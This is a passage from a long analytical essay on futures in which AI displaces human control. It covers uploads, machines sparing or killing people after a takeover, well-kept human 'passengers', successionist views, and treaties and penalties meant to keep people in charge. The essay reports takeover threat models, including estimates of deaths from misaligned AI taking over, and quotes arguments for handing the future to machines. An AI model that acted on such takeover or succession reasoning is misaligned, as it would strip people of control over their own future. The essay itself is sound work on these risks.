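Uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, would remove the delay. No one can do this for a human brain yet. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world in which uploading has become cheap. Its typical "em" (short for emulation) runs about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, so in the calculation above the person's share of the work would speed up as much as the machine's.

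This would keep human minds at the centre of the economy, but Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people, because employers would copy the most productive workers. Competition among copies would hold wages near the cost of running an em. People who had not become ems would live outside the em economy, mostly on investments (the retired-owner position discussed earlier). The em age might last only a year or two in ordinary human time.

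Kurzweil thinks an upload would be conscious if it reproduced the right arrangement of information, just as a photograph looks the same whether the file is on a floppy disk or a USB drive. But copying a file leaves the original in place. If scanning left the brain intact, the person scanned would be as slow and mortal as before.

Hanson assumes that nobody can alter ems very much. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) instead imagines uploads that learn to split their mental abilities into modules and trade them. An upload might stop doing arithmetic because a specialist firm does it better, then hire a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to think for themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. More efficient competitors would gradually displace these uploads.

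Bostrom admits that abilities might work well only if they developed together, and that human-like minds could then remain the most efficient. But he sees no strong reason to expect this, since human minds suit the limits of human brains and software need not have those limits. Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), lists people's present inability to outsource their thinking among the limits that have protected human nature from competition.

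It is hard to say when an edited upload would stop being the original person. Using a calculator does not make someone a different person, but if each change replaced 1% of what was left of the original mind, about 37% would remain after 100 changes and less than 1% after 500. Philosophers who define identity as an unbroken chain of memory and character might still say the person had survived. But Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival can come in degrees, and by that standard very little of the person would be left.

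A person's aims are the part that matters most for agency. An upload could replace its memory for faces and still pursue the same ambitions. But aims can also be a handicap, because an upload that wants evenings off to listen to music will do less work than one that doesn't. If the uploads that compete best are the ones that multiply, those that keep up with the machines will tend to be those that have kept the least of the original person.

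Bostrom's worst case is a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder case, the inhabitants are conscious but spend their lives on dull, intense work because love, games and art no longer help them compete. He does not claim that either will happen, but he argues that past progress is no guarantee against them, partly because present conditions are unusual. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and children take years to grow up, whereas uploads could copy themselves at will. If one upload's copies doubled every week, there would be more than eight billion after 33 weeks, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep raising their average income.

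Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because advanced minds could prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. He also doubts that anyone could prevent every unwanted kind of mind from arising without stopping society from changing. He prefers to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life for its own sake.

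A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom thinks it would take a *singleton*, a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine, and people would have very different amounts of influence under each. Under a machine, evolution would be controlled, but perhaps not by people.

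### Futures for people who stay as they are

Unaugmented people might at first be the majority. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On eating the sun* expects that, in any roughly democratic future, the vast majority would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. But if augmented people and machines came to hold most of the power, the fate of unaugmented people would depend on what sustained them.

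| Future | What would sustain people | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reserve | A stronger party's wish to conserve them | It finds a use it prefers for the space |
| Wards of a guardian AI | The guardian's concern for their welfare | Its values change, or it misunderstands them |
| Tolerated minority | Rights that stronger groups respect | Those groups no longer want to enforce the rights |
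| Gradual disappearance | Parents who choose to have unaugmented children | Nearly every family chooses enhancement |
| Displacement by fitter minds | Rules that limit competition for resources | Some competitors escape the rules |

Musk has suggested the reserve as one possible outcome. In the Axios interview, he points out that the other apes occupy small corners of the world, and that even their jungles are like large cages. A human example is North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, where the inhabitants reject contact with outsiders and India's government forbids visits. The islanders govern themselves but have no say in the Indian policy that protects them or in the emissions that raise the sea around them.

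A reserve could also stop people from changing their minds and joining the machines later. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, argues that people living on a tiny share of resources could never grow to match the strongest superintelligences, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. They could be comfortable and even improve themselves, but they would fail the recovery test as long as their share stayed fixed.

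The physicist Max Tegmark sets out a range of futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and several of them help to separate a reserve from guardianship. His "zookeeper" keeps some people around for its own purposes, and they feel like animals in a zoo. His "benevolent dictator" runs society for people's good, and most of them accept this. The first would have no reason to keep people if it lost interest in them, while the second would have a reason as long as its values lasted. (Whether life under a benevolent dictator would be a good one is the subject of the next section.)

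Tegmark's "protector god" looks after people mainly by intervening in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People might hold elections, run laboratories and believe they were directing their own future. If it would quietly reverse any choice that mattered, they would have formal authority without effective influence, with no way to find out.

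The Amish of North America show that a minority can reject much of the technology around it and still flourish. Their population has doubled about every 20 years. Their way of life depends on outside protection, such as a 1972 Supreme Court decision that let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But that protection comes from other humans, and the Amish can vote and sell furniture to their neighbours. Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" would extend this kind of tolerance to humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences living in peace under property rights, but the machines would need a reason to respect the rights of people who had nothing they wanted.

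Unaugmented people could also disappear without anyone mistreating them. According to ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* that genetic engineering, cyborg technology and artificial life will offer powers so attractive that people's descendants will choose to have them. On this view, *Homo sapiens* would die out through these choices within roughly a century.

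For that timing to hold, very few people could refuse augmentation. A century is about four generations. If half the children of unaugmented parents were augmented in each generation and family sizes stayed equal, one person in 16 would still be unaugmented at the end, or about 500 million out of eight billion. For fewer than a million to remain, the share augmented in each generation would have to be about 90%. Refusers might also have larger families, as the Amish do. Adults could speed up the change by augmenting themselves, but it seems unlikely that unaugmented people would disappear completely by choice within a century.

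It is also unclear how free the choice would be. If employers hired only augmented workers, parents might choose enhancement for a child they would rather have left alone. Harari adds that people may soon be able to engineer their own desires, so the harder question is "What do we want to want?" Someone who had altered their desires could sincerely approve of the result, but that would be weak evidence that the change was a good idea.

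Displacement is the least voluntary of these futures. Bostrom describes two ways competitors could defeat people. The competitors might take everything and leave people extinct, or people might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero. The second outcome closely resembles the passenger condition. Bostrom calls it a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

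### How cheaply machines could spare people

One reason for optimism is that people need so little. From the Sun, Earth is a tiny disc. The share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where *r* is Earth's radius, about 6,370 km, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than half a billionth of its energy. Some writers conclude that machines would have no reason to bother people.

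Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would not give a stranger $77 just because he had $170 billion, although $77 is the same fraction of his wealth. He might spend $77 on something he wanted, but mainly because he wanted it rather than because he was rich. Trade would not reliably help either, because a machine that valued what people made would still not give them sunlight in exchange if it could use that sunlight to make the same things more efficiently.

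Yudkowsky's argument defeats the claim that size alone would protect people, but he accepts that a machine that did care about people could keep them alive with very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Producing their food would take much more energy, but there is plenty of sunlight to spare.

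Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks machines would sacrifice more by slowing their industrial expansion to keep Earth habitable than by giving up sunlight. He estimates that slowing down would probably delay them by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of those resources.

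An AI that valued human survival at even a billionth of everything else it wanted might spare people. For comparison, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is roughly $100,000, and people spend far more than that protecting gorillas. Nate Soares thinks an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them, as some people still keep horses, but he argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

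Greenblatt identifies conditions in which a billionth would not be enough. An impatient AI that valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.8% of what it wanted in a month's delay, so it would have to care about people some eight million times more than that to accept the delay. Machines might also be rivals. If their industries doubled every month, an AI that waited a month for people's sake would have an industry half the size of its competitors'. An AI might also never get around to such a minor priority, as people often don't. And a very weak preference for keeping people alive would do little to restrain an AI that found it useful to kill them during a takeover.

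The kind of care a machine has for people also matters. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" could interpret that preference in ways that would not give people a good future. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or edit people to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove painful parasites from nature.

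These examples are better evidence that the future won't be good than that people won't survive. People living forever under the values of the 2020s would be alive and meet the definition of passengers. But in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill everyone.

Greenblatt disagrees. He guesses that AIs that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and perhaps 30% likely to have a large one. A commenter on his post puts the chance of even a little care at no more than 10–15%, partly because developers who could make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. John Clark Levin expects people to fight back rather than let industry destroy their habitat, so he predicts either relatively few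 deaths or extinction.

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects the survivors to be disempowered. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

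## Whether well-kept passengers would have lost anything

If survivors of an AI takeover were hungry or afraid, it would be obvious what they had lost. Whether people have lost anything is harder to judge in a future where everything else goes well. Suppose people are healthy and rich, and nobody tells them whom to marry, what to read or how to spend the day. Machines that sincerely care about them make all the large decisions, such as what the laws are, how many people there should be and who may mine the asteroids. People can never change these decisions.

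In this test case the machines are not cruel and will keep caring for people, so any loss must come from people's lack of influence itself.

### Which agency is gone

These passengers have kept their personal agency but lost their collective agency. Even if a billion of them agreed on a different energy policy, they could not enact it.

The two kinds of agency are harder to separate than this suggests. Suppose every couple has three children, who grow up and do the same. The population grows by half in each generation, so eight billion people become about 27 trillion after 20 generations, or roughly 500 years. Few decisions are more personal than how many children to have, yet machines in charge of everything large would eventually have to limit family size. They would face the same problem with a group that wanted to found a city under its own laws or settle another planet, so passengers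 would be completely free only in choices whose effects stayed small.

Some shared decisions could stay with people too. A village could decide how to use its green, and a choir could vote out its conductor. The passengers would then lose only part of their personal and collective agency, and how much they lost would depend on which decisions the machines took over.

### What the loss might consist of

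The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who act and answer for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can help or harm. Everybody is normally both. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), he argues that machines could make people less able and less willing to act as agents, so that they mainly receive benefits. He thinks this would matter to a whole civilisation, because liberal democracy relies on citizens who take responsibility.

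If the people of a river town build their own flood defences, they have to argue about the cost, and some of them will deserve credit or blame for the result. If machines deal with the flood before anyone notices the water rising, the townspeople are safer, but none of them has done anything well or badly.

Passengers would still have promises to keep, friends to comfort and children to bring up, all of which take moral agency. Danaher became fairly hopeful. In *Automation and Utopia* (also 2019), he argues that people should welcome the end of work and could flourish in a life built largely around games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People still play chess, although machines play it far better. Games answer the worry about idleness well, but they answer the worry about responsibility less well,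 because part of what makes something a game is that little depends on who wins.

Philip Pettit's account of freedom raises an objection that would apply even if passengers stayed energetic and responsible. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he discusses Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but the law and custom of the time allow him to stop her whenever he likes. Pettit argues that Nora is unfree because she can act only as long as Torvald permits it. A kinder husband would make her happier, but he would still have the power to stop her.

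Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that people lose freedom to the extent that somebody is likely to interfere with them. On this view, Nora would lose no freedom if Torvald were certain never to interfere. But passengers need their guardian's goodwill to last forever, and small risks add up. If the guardian had a one in 10,000 chance of turning against people in any year, its goodwill would be 99% likely to last a century but only 37% likely to last 10,000 years. Pettit could add that his argument doesn't depend on the odds, since Nora would have the same standing however safe she was.

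A better reply is that a machine with fixed values might have no discretion to abuse. The climate constrains everyone without dominating them, because it has no will. A guardian that could not alter its own values would be more like a constitution than like Torvald. But Pettit holds that laws leave people free only if the people share control of them, so a constitution that nobody could amend or challenge would not satisfy him.

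Machines that looked after people would also have to take sides in disputes about values. Gray, in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, argues that what counts as a problem is a value judgement, which greater intelligence cannot settle. A rising divorce rate may be a sign that families are breaking down or that women have become freer to leave. Legal assisted dying may respect people's autonomy or devalue lives that others think not worth living. Machines that settled such questions for everyone would impose one answer on people who held the other, however well they looked after both groups.

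Human governments do this as well. Parliaments legalise assisted dying or forbid it, and the losing side has to live with the result. But the losers can campaign, win the next election and change the law, which passengers could not do. The machines could reduce the problem by letting communities live by different rules, but they would still have to decide which differences to allow, for instance in how parents may treat their children.

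People who object to comfortable futures most often raise Robert Nozick's *experience machine* thought experiment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. He expects most readers to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and not only to have the matching experiences.

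This applies less to the test case than it might seem, because the passengers' friends and novels are real. The experience machine would be a fair comparison only if the passengers falsely believed they were governing themselves, as they would under Tegmark's hidden "protector god".

Nozick also imagined a *result machine*, which produces whatever results a person would have produced. This is much closer to the passengers' position, because the results are real and only the person's part in them is missing. For Nozick, the most disturbing thing about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". The parallel is imperfect, because most people would feel cheated if a machine wrote their novel, but perhaps not if one negotiated their country's fishing quotas.

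People may also refuse to plug in partly because they prefer whatever they already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. This makes the passenger case hard to judge from outside. People who have always had some influence over events may overestimate how bad it would be to lose it, and people born as passengers might be attached to their condition merely because it was familiar.

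Iain M. Banks explored the case at greater length in his Culture novels, where people live in abundance among the Minds, superintelligent machines that run the ships and artificial worlds. Banks plainly liked the Culture, but he gave it one desire that it could not satisfy from within, "the urge not to feel useless". Its citizens meet this need partly by interfering with less advanced civilisations. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), hates the Culture because machines run it.

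Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) argues that the Minds, rather than the humans, have become the main characters. The humans have adventures, but their choices hardly affect history compared with those of the Minds. Yudkowsky objects to people sharing a society with persons so far above them, more than to their having powerful tools. He would prefer to start with an AI that was not a person, leaving people room to grow into something greater at their own pace.

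One reply is that the Culture's people have more say than this suggests. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks describes a society in which any citizen can propose a vote on any issue, and groups that disagree can leave. But their votes may give them only formal authority, since the Minds are so much better informed. Yudkowsky's remedy, an AI that is not a person, works only if the AI also leaves large matters for people to decide. Such an AI would have no story of its own to overshadow anybody's, but if it settled every large matter, people would be just as unable to change the outcome.

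### Why the loss might be small

Most people have never controlled the course of history. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a vote in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result. For a voter who would have paid $60 million to choose the president, that chance was worth about a dollar. The passenger gives up that influence and receives good health, wealth and probably a better-run world.

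The calculation counts only the influence each person has alone. Sixty million voters acting together can remove a government, but no number of passengers could. The calculation also doesn't explain why people have cared so much about having a vote. Suffragettes went to prison for it, though none of them could have expected to decide an election. They were objecting to a law that ranked them below men. Passengers would have no such complaint against one another, since nobody would have a vote that counted. It is hard to predict whether they would feel the same humiliation towards machines, because the machines people now use without resentment, such as calculators, don't govern them.

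Children are another example of people living well under decisions they did not make. A happy seven-year-old loses nothing when her parents choose her school. But good parents are preparing her to choose for herself, and she would have a serious complaint if they were still choosing for her at 40. Citizens likewise accept the decisions of unelected judges and central bankers in countries where an elected parliament can change those officials' powers. These examples show that people can live well without control for a time or in some matters, but not that they can do so permanently and in all major matters.

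An essay on Edge, a website for scientists and other thinkers, makes the case more cheerfully. It predicts that *Homo sapiens* will be a footnote in a thousand years and asks whether any thoughtful person wants humanity to be "evolution's final word". It argues that machines would draw on what people contribute instead of destroying them, because intelligence grows more powerful with every connection. People might look back fondly on owning their time, but on most days the rapid growth of knowledge would seem a fair exchange. The essay says their contribution would gradually fade, and that by then "we may not actually care".

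That last prediction is quite believable, but it is poor evidence that the loss would not matter. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People often stop wanting what they cannot have. The passengers' contentment would be better evidence if they had lived both with and without influence, or if they had declined a chance to regain it, but passengers by definition cannot regain it.

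Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines more carefully what would be left to live for. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do everything and society is well run. People would not need to work, and many of their pastimes would also lose their practical purpose. There would be no reason to go to the gym if a pill made everyone fit, or to shop for a sofa if a machine could choose one they would like better.

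Bostrom finds five sorts of value that do not depend on being useful:

- pleasure, which could be far more intense and lasting than it is now;
- the quality of experience, such as enjoying things that are beautiful or true;
- activities worth doing for their own sake;
- purposes that people adopt deliberately, as players do in a game;
- purposes that come from relationships and traditions, such as honouring an ancestor in a way that a machine could not do on one's behalf.

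The last of these is probably the most important for passengers, because it gives people something that only they can do. A daughter might want her father to write the speech for her wedding even if a machine could write a better one.

*Deep Utopia* is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a life without usefulness must be empty. But usefulness is different from control. An heir who hires managers for everything may be of no use to anybody and still decide where the money goes, and something can be indispensable, as a mitochondrion is to its cell, without deciding anything. Bostrom shows that people could live well without being useful, but that doesn't settle whether they would miss being in charge. People in a solved world might even set its aims and have machines carry them out, in which case those people would not be passengers.

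### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former adviser to the Trump White House on AI policy, thinks that much of the AI industry has already given up on keeping people in charge. He made this claim in a lecture to Harvard's Department of Government on 22 October 2026. The published text, *The Silent Consensus*, begins with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

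Ball's main example takes the competitive argument for gradual disempowerment to its conclusion. A company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, and it outperforms even rivals whose employees use AI. Its human managers and owners can only slow it down, so they have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people.

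Ball accepts that the result might be pleasant. Machines that held people "in high intrinsic regard" could share their wealth with them, which is close to the test case. Or a few people might keep extraordinary power, or everyone might become irrelevant together. All of these futures end human primacy, which is what Ball objects to. He calls the expectation that this will happen a silent consensus because people in the industry seldom state it, and usually whisper when they do. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

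Some prominent people have been anything but silent. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* collects several examples. Elon Musk has said that in the long term AI is "gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". The investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, before answering yes. In 2017, Sam Altman, now Ball's chief executive, guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.)

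The historian Jill Lepore makes a more political version of the charge in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with Hedges. She describes a small and powerful group in Silicon Valley that wants to replace liberal democracy with automated systems. She connects their ideas with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, whose members wanted engineers to govern instead of politicians. Lepore and Ball could both be right about the few famous men they have in mind, but those men are a poor sample of the industry, and neither the quotations nor the lecture shows what most of its employees expect.

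Ball offers one piece of evidence against the prediction itself. He argues that five or ten years ago, believers in the consensus would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment and disempowerment than they have. He is probably right that they overestimated the speed, but slow displacement so far is much weaker evidence of where the process ends. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. He told his audience that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

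He wants people to stay in charge because of what he calls "human chauvinism". The fullest account of this view is in The Harvard Salient, a student publication. On this view, humanity is justified in keeping control because it built civilisation, and AI systems may join the conversation but must recognise that it is a "human conversation".

The Salient's critic agrees with Ball's conclusion but thinks he has not justified it. Ball speaks of wealth, knowledge and freedom, but does not explain what makes human life valuable or human rule good. He hopes people will use AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded", but the critic argues that knowing more would not make the heads of AI companies care more about other people's autonomy. The critic would instead base the case on virtue, meaning people's freedom to choose and their capacity to choose well. The article also suggests a commercial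 motive, since a company that told its customers how to live would lose some of them.

The complaint is fair, but basing people's claim to rule on their capacity for virtue might make matters worse, because a machine with more virtue would then have a better claim. The same goes for reason, creativity or any other admirable quality a machine might acquire. Levine (2026), in *what about human life is essential to preserve?*, notes that technology has already unsettled many definitions of humanity based on such qualities. In 1900, people could define themselves as the creatures who worked, who understood the tools they made and who alone could reason in language. Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar whose book is discussed in Wisdom of Crowds, uses the term "remainder humanism" for the habit of falling back on whatever machines still do badly to define what is human.

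Ball's chauvinism avoids this problem because it does not depend on people being better at anything, but it can look like prejudice. Persuasion's *Yes, Human Beings Are Exceptional* rejects the comparison between favouring humans and racism on the grounds that racists are wrong about the facts, since skin colour does not affect moral worth. The question is then whether the qualities that make people human do affect it. This argument works fairly well when people are compared with nematode worms. When they are compared with a superintelligence, the case for favouring humans again depends on comparing qualities, and the superintelligence's might be superior.

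People can defend human self-government without relying on prejudice or claiming superiority. The citizens of a badly governed country have a right not to be annexed by a better-governed neighbour, even if annexation would improve their roads and hospitals, because the country's future is theirs to live in. People could claim the same right for humanity without showing that they govern well. But a right to self-government covers only one's own affairs. It would not entitle people to rule over machines that had interests of their own, so it supports less than the primacy Ball wants.

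### Those who would welcome a successor

Other people think humanity should hand over the future gladly. Critics call them *successionists*. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, is the most distinguished of them. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. His argument has four steps:

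1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step matters because it rules out a collective decision to stop. It is also the one people could most easily prove wrong, since they have sometimes agreed to restrain a technology without a world government. The fourth step does not account for institutions that might limit what intelligent systems control, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

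Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good, and Sutton gives separate reasons for thinking it is. He sees the change from self-replicating life to designed intelligence as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. In his view, they can choose to regard the machines as their offspring, and should not feel that being here first entitles them to the best of everything, which is almost the opposite of Ball's appeal to history.

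Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile account, quotes Sutton as saying that machines might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". People can take pride in machines as their offspring without accepting this, just as parents can be proud of their children without giving them the house, and would object strongly if the children forced them out.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the interview series *The Trajectory*, would welcome a successor to humanity only if it met certain conditions. His essay *A Worthy Successor* describes a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that one would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep expanding what it can do and experience. An AI that was merely powerful would not qualify, so his view also gives him a reason to oppose careless development.

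Faggella's guests differ about what the successor should be. The astronomer Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian evolution and intelligence that designs its own descendants. According to The Trajectory, he thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse future, not losing the species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a milder answer, in which the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI. People could belong to it and help direct it, so they need not be passengers.

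About 100 people attended Faggella's symposium on the idea, held in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), which summarises a report in *Wired*. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the writer David A. Price calls people drawn to the idea "cheerful apocalyptics". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) calls for a new humanism in response to them.

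If Faggella is right, well-kept passengers would have lost something and ought to accept the loss, because control would have passed to a being that could do more good with it. If this being could experience a thousand times as much joy and understanding as all of humanity, someone who thought that only the total mattered would have to prefer its aims whenever they conflicted with humanity's.

One objection is that nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious. A very capable system with no experiences might pass every behavioural test, and people who had handed over the future to it could not correct the mistake. This is a good reason to go slowly, and Faggella could accept it. Another objection would remain even if the tests were perfect. Living people have plans and attachments that give them claims of their own, and a larger total of value elsewhere does not cancel those claims,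 just as a neighbour does not come to own somebody's house by being able to enjoy it more. Philosophers who care only about total value will disagree, as they did long before AI.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread because people who take the risks of AI seriously find them painful to think about, and believing that replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the distress. This may well be true of some believers, but it does not make them wrong, and the belief that people will obviously stay in charge is also comforting.

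### What people want

Surveys give only indirect evidence of what the public would think of a future that was certain to be safe and comfortable but in which people had no say. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported the same year that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Pew's question was about personal agency and the institute's combined control with safety, so neither tested whether people would accept such a future.

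Human behaviour suggests that most people would refuse to be well-kept passengers. People try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all three, and each of these is a way of gaining control over their surroundings. If people strive for that control, then humanity's deepest shared wishes probably include staying in charge of its own future. A machine that served those wishes faithfully could not rule people for their own good, because ruling them would defeat one of the things they wanted most. Even a peaceful and prosperous handover might then feel like a disaster to those living through it.

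The argument is weak where it infers that people value control for its own sake because they seek it. People gather resources mostly to get other things, such as security, comfort and the respect of their neighbours. If machines supplied those, the desire for control might fade, just as few people who have running water want to own a well. People also gladly give up control when they trust someone to use it better, as they do when they board an aircraft, but they seldom agree to give it up permanently.

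John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting people's choices is their freedom, and this choice would give it up. A generation that voted unanimously to become passengers would be making a similar contract on behalf of its descendants as well as itself.

Machines that cared about people could avoid the problem by asking each generation whether the machines should keep making all the major decisions, and obeying the answer. Suppose they held a vote every 30 years and kept people informed and skilled enough to take over. If people voted yes every time, their daily lives might be exactly the same as in the test case, but they would not be passengers, because they could have voted no.

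## Proposals for keeping people in charge

Developers would have to build a regular vote of that kind into their machines, and a competitor could save time and money by leaving it out. Every proposal for keeping people in charge faces this problem, because people slow an organisation down and whoever does without them gains an advantage.

### Making it unprofitable to remove people

Suppose two firms each choose whether to keep people in their decisions. Their profits depend on both choices:

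| | Second firm keeps people | Second firm removes them |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps people** | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| **First firm removes them** | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

Each firm earns 3 if both keep people and 1 if both remove them. If only one removes them, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by removing people, whatever the other does, so both remove them and earn 1 instead of 3.

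A penalty above 2 for removing people reverses this. With a penalty of 3, a firm that removes people earns 2 if its rival keeps them and loses 2 if its rival doesn't, so keeping people is better in both cases. A penalty of 1.5 is too small, because one firm could remove people, pay the penalty and still make 3.5, while its rival could do no better than keep people and earn nothing. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

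Firms that expect to compete for years might keep people in charge without a penalty, because each could threaten to remove people permanently if the other did. With these profits, the threat works if the firms value next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. It fails if the first firm to remove people gains a lead that the other can never close.

A legislature can set penalties within its own country. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Those penalties would surely be large enough to deter violations,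 but the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), written before November's midterm elections.

Nobody has that kind of authority over both the United States and China. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese officials could say the same about the United States.

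The most detailed plan for international penalties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that could impose sanctions on states that refuse to join.

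A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-grade chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous. They also say the political will does not yet exist.

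Later events support them. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments have begun a dialogue on AI and are setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Warnings might help reveal a breach, but they would not remove the benefit of committing one.

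### Limits on what companies build and how fast

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

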